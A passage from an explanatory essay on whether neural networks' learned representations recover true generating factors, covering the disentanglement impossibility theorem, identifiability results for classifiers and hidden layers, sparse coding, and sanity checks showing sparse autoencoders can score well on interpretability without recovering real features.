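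The theorem starts with two or more independent, continuous factors z that generate the data as x = g(z). In the simplest case, two factors follow the same bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables, each a mixture of both originals, that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same data from the new variables. For other distributions, you can convert each factor to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back. So any set of such factors has infinitely many fully mixed alternatives that fit the data equally well. The signs a and b gave a discrete example, since a and ab are also independent and fair. A method that uses only x can't be correct for both sets of factors.

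Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to see how much this matters in practice. They tested six methods on seven datasets, using six penalty strengths per method and 50 random starts for each strength. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. The researchers also couldn't reliably identify the good runs without labels. Settings chosen using one dataset and one score did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when tested with a new random start on the same dataset and score, but only 54.9% of the time when both the dataset and the score changed.

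Of the six disentanglement scores that Locatello and colleagues used, five correlated with one another, strongly on some datasets and mildly on others, but the sixth, modularity, did not. Higher scores also did not reliably mean that a classifier trained on the representation needed fewer examples. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so disentanglement could still help where it succeeds.

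### What assumptions can add

The theorem does not rule out methods that make stronger assumptions. Identifiability theory is the study of which assumptions are enough to recover the factors, and how precisely. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains the basic approach for linear models. Rotating the factors and adjusting the weights to match leaves the data unchanged, so one adds an assumption that the rotated factors would violate. For example, one might assume that each factor affects only a few observed variables, or that the factors don't follow a bell curve.

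Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, applied this approach to ordinary classifiers. They assume that each class c has a central vector v_c on a sphere, that the factors z of its examples scatter around that vector in a bell shape with concentration κ, and that different factors always give different inputs. If the classes are equally common, the correct log-odds between classes c and c′ are

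κ(v_c − v_c′)·z

A classifier with a linear last layer calculates the log-odds between classes c and c′ as (w_c − w_c′)·f(x), where f(x) is its representation. If the classifier is perfectly trained, these log-odds equal the correct values for every pair of classes. With enough classes in enough directions, this is possible only if f(x) is a linear function of the true factors z. The network then represents those factors up to a linear transformation, without having been given labels for them.

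The conclusion depends heavily on Reizinger and colleagues' assumption that examples scatter in a bell shape in the coordinates z, which makes the log-odds linear in z. The network therefore recovers the coordinates in which examples scatter that way. Only experiments can show whether those are the factors a person would name. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiments, simple classifiers did recover the recorded factors of synthetic datasets up to a linear map, and linear probes could read approximate factors from models trained on ImageNet.

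A linear map can still mix every factor into every unit. *DSReg* (2026), which aims to recover the factors one by one, notes that if the factors follow bell curves, a JEPA (the predictive type of network that Balestriero and LeCun used) can identify them only up to a rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA), the usual remedy, can't undo this rotation because it searches for axes along which the data are statistically independent, and a rotated set of such factors is just as independent as the original.

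*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run leads to the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that generated the data. Researchers can test statistical identifiability by retraining the network, but they need to know the factors to test structural identifiability.

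They proved a version of the first claim for hidden layers. Suppose training fixes a network's outputs, and the layers between the representation and the output change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then two training runs give the same representation up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

ε = cΔ√(2L + L²)

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. If L is 0, the runs agree exactly. The square root makes the bound sensitive to small distortions, since L = 0.01 already gives 14% of cΔ. The stretched network, whose second layer multiplies one direction by 10 and the other by 0.1, has L = 9, so the theorem says almost nothing about it.

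To go from statistical to structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that the data-generating process also roughly preserves distances. They then use ICA to find the individual factors. On synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA separated the factors about as well as the best specialised methods. In a large model of cell images, ICA separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, and predictions on new data improved substantially. This is good evidence that the separation is useful, but it is again evidence about performance, because nobody knows the true factors of those cell images.

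### Readable features as a substitute

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose a way to continue when the factors are unknown. They combine three steps:

1. Use identifiability theory to argue that a trained network represents the true factors linearly.
2. Use sparse coding to separate them. This rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
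3. Check the result by how interpretable the separated features are to people.

The first two steps don't fit together perfectly, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem about classifiers assumes as many units as factors, but sparse coding is needed mainly when there are more factors than units. For the second step, they rely on a result that N factors, of which at most K are active at once, can be recovered from roughly a constant times K log(N/K) units. With a million factors and at most 20 active at once, that is about 216 units times the constant.

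The third step assumes that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture. For example, a unit that responds only to elephants makes more sense to people than one that responds to elephants and balls. The formal version defines true features as having an interpretability of 1 and any mixture as having less. A high score is evidence of true features only if wrong features don't also get high scores. That condition is built into the definition, so the definition can't show that it holds.

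One common test is word intrusion. A person sees several words that strongly activate a feature, plus one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. The intruder is easy to spot in "one, two, three, elephant", but Klindt and colleagues point out that the right answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

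A 2012 study by Brian Murphy and colleagues compared two kinds of word embedding. One came from singular value decomposition, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and the other from non-negative sparse embedding, which describes each word with a few positive values. The two predicted human behaviour and brain signals about equally well but differed greatly in interpretability. Precision on the interpretability test was 46.33% for the singular value decomposition embeddings and 92.33% for the sparse ones.

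The embeddings are about equally good by the first two standards, but one is far better by the third. The results don't conflict. A model that predicts brain signals can combine many coordinates at once, so it matters little which axes carry the information, whereas a person doing the intrusion test sees one coordinate at a time. The 46-point difference therefore reflects how the embedding is read, and does not show that the sparse embedding contained twice as much meaning.

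### Do people read what the network uses?

Sparse autoencoders are the main current tool for the second step. They learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Researchers commonly judge them by how well they reconstruct the activations and how well a short description predicts when each feature is active.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four sparse autoencoder designs on synthetic activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9%.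 The features were therefore recoverable, but the other three designs had found different directions that also reconstructed the data fairly well.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The autoencoders could be expected to miss the rarest features, which appeared about once in 300,000 examples, but the explained variance didn't show how many features were missing.

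One test on real language models, whose true features are unknown, compared fully trained autoencoders with three deliberately restricted versions. The first had its feature directions fixed at random values, and the second had random, fixed values for the weights that determine when each feature is active. The third could adjust its feature directions, but their cosine similarity to the random starting directions had to stay at 0.8 or above. If interpretability scores identify a model's real features, a fully trained autoencoder should score much higher than all three.

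The fully trained autoencoder barely beat the restricted one in a test of how well its features could be described. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, and another copy used the description to predict which passages would activate the feature. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and about 0.87 for the restricted one. They also performed about equally well in a test of editing facts, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one scored 0.72.

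The third version was only partly random, however. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to the starting direction. In the 2,304-dimensional space of one of the models, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoder had plenty of room to learn. The versions with truly fixed parts did worse, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training, and scoring about 0.6 on editing. With random activation weights, only about 30% of the features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

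Even so, 30% is a lot for features whose activation patterns nobody trained. Because language is full of regularities, a large enough set of random directions will include some that mostly respond to recognisable kinds of text. The interpretability test checks whether a description matches a feature's activations without using the model's output, so a readable feature can reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. A network can also compute correctly with codes that nobody can read.

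Korznikov et al. use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and suggest their handicapped versions as a minimum standard for new designs. Another check is to train the same autoencoder twice and compare the features. Korznikov et al. and Klindt et al. both cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two runs learn different features, at most one can have found exactly the features the network uses, even if people can interpret both sets.
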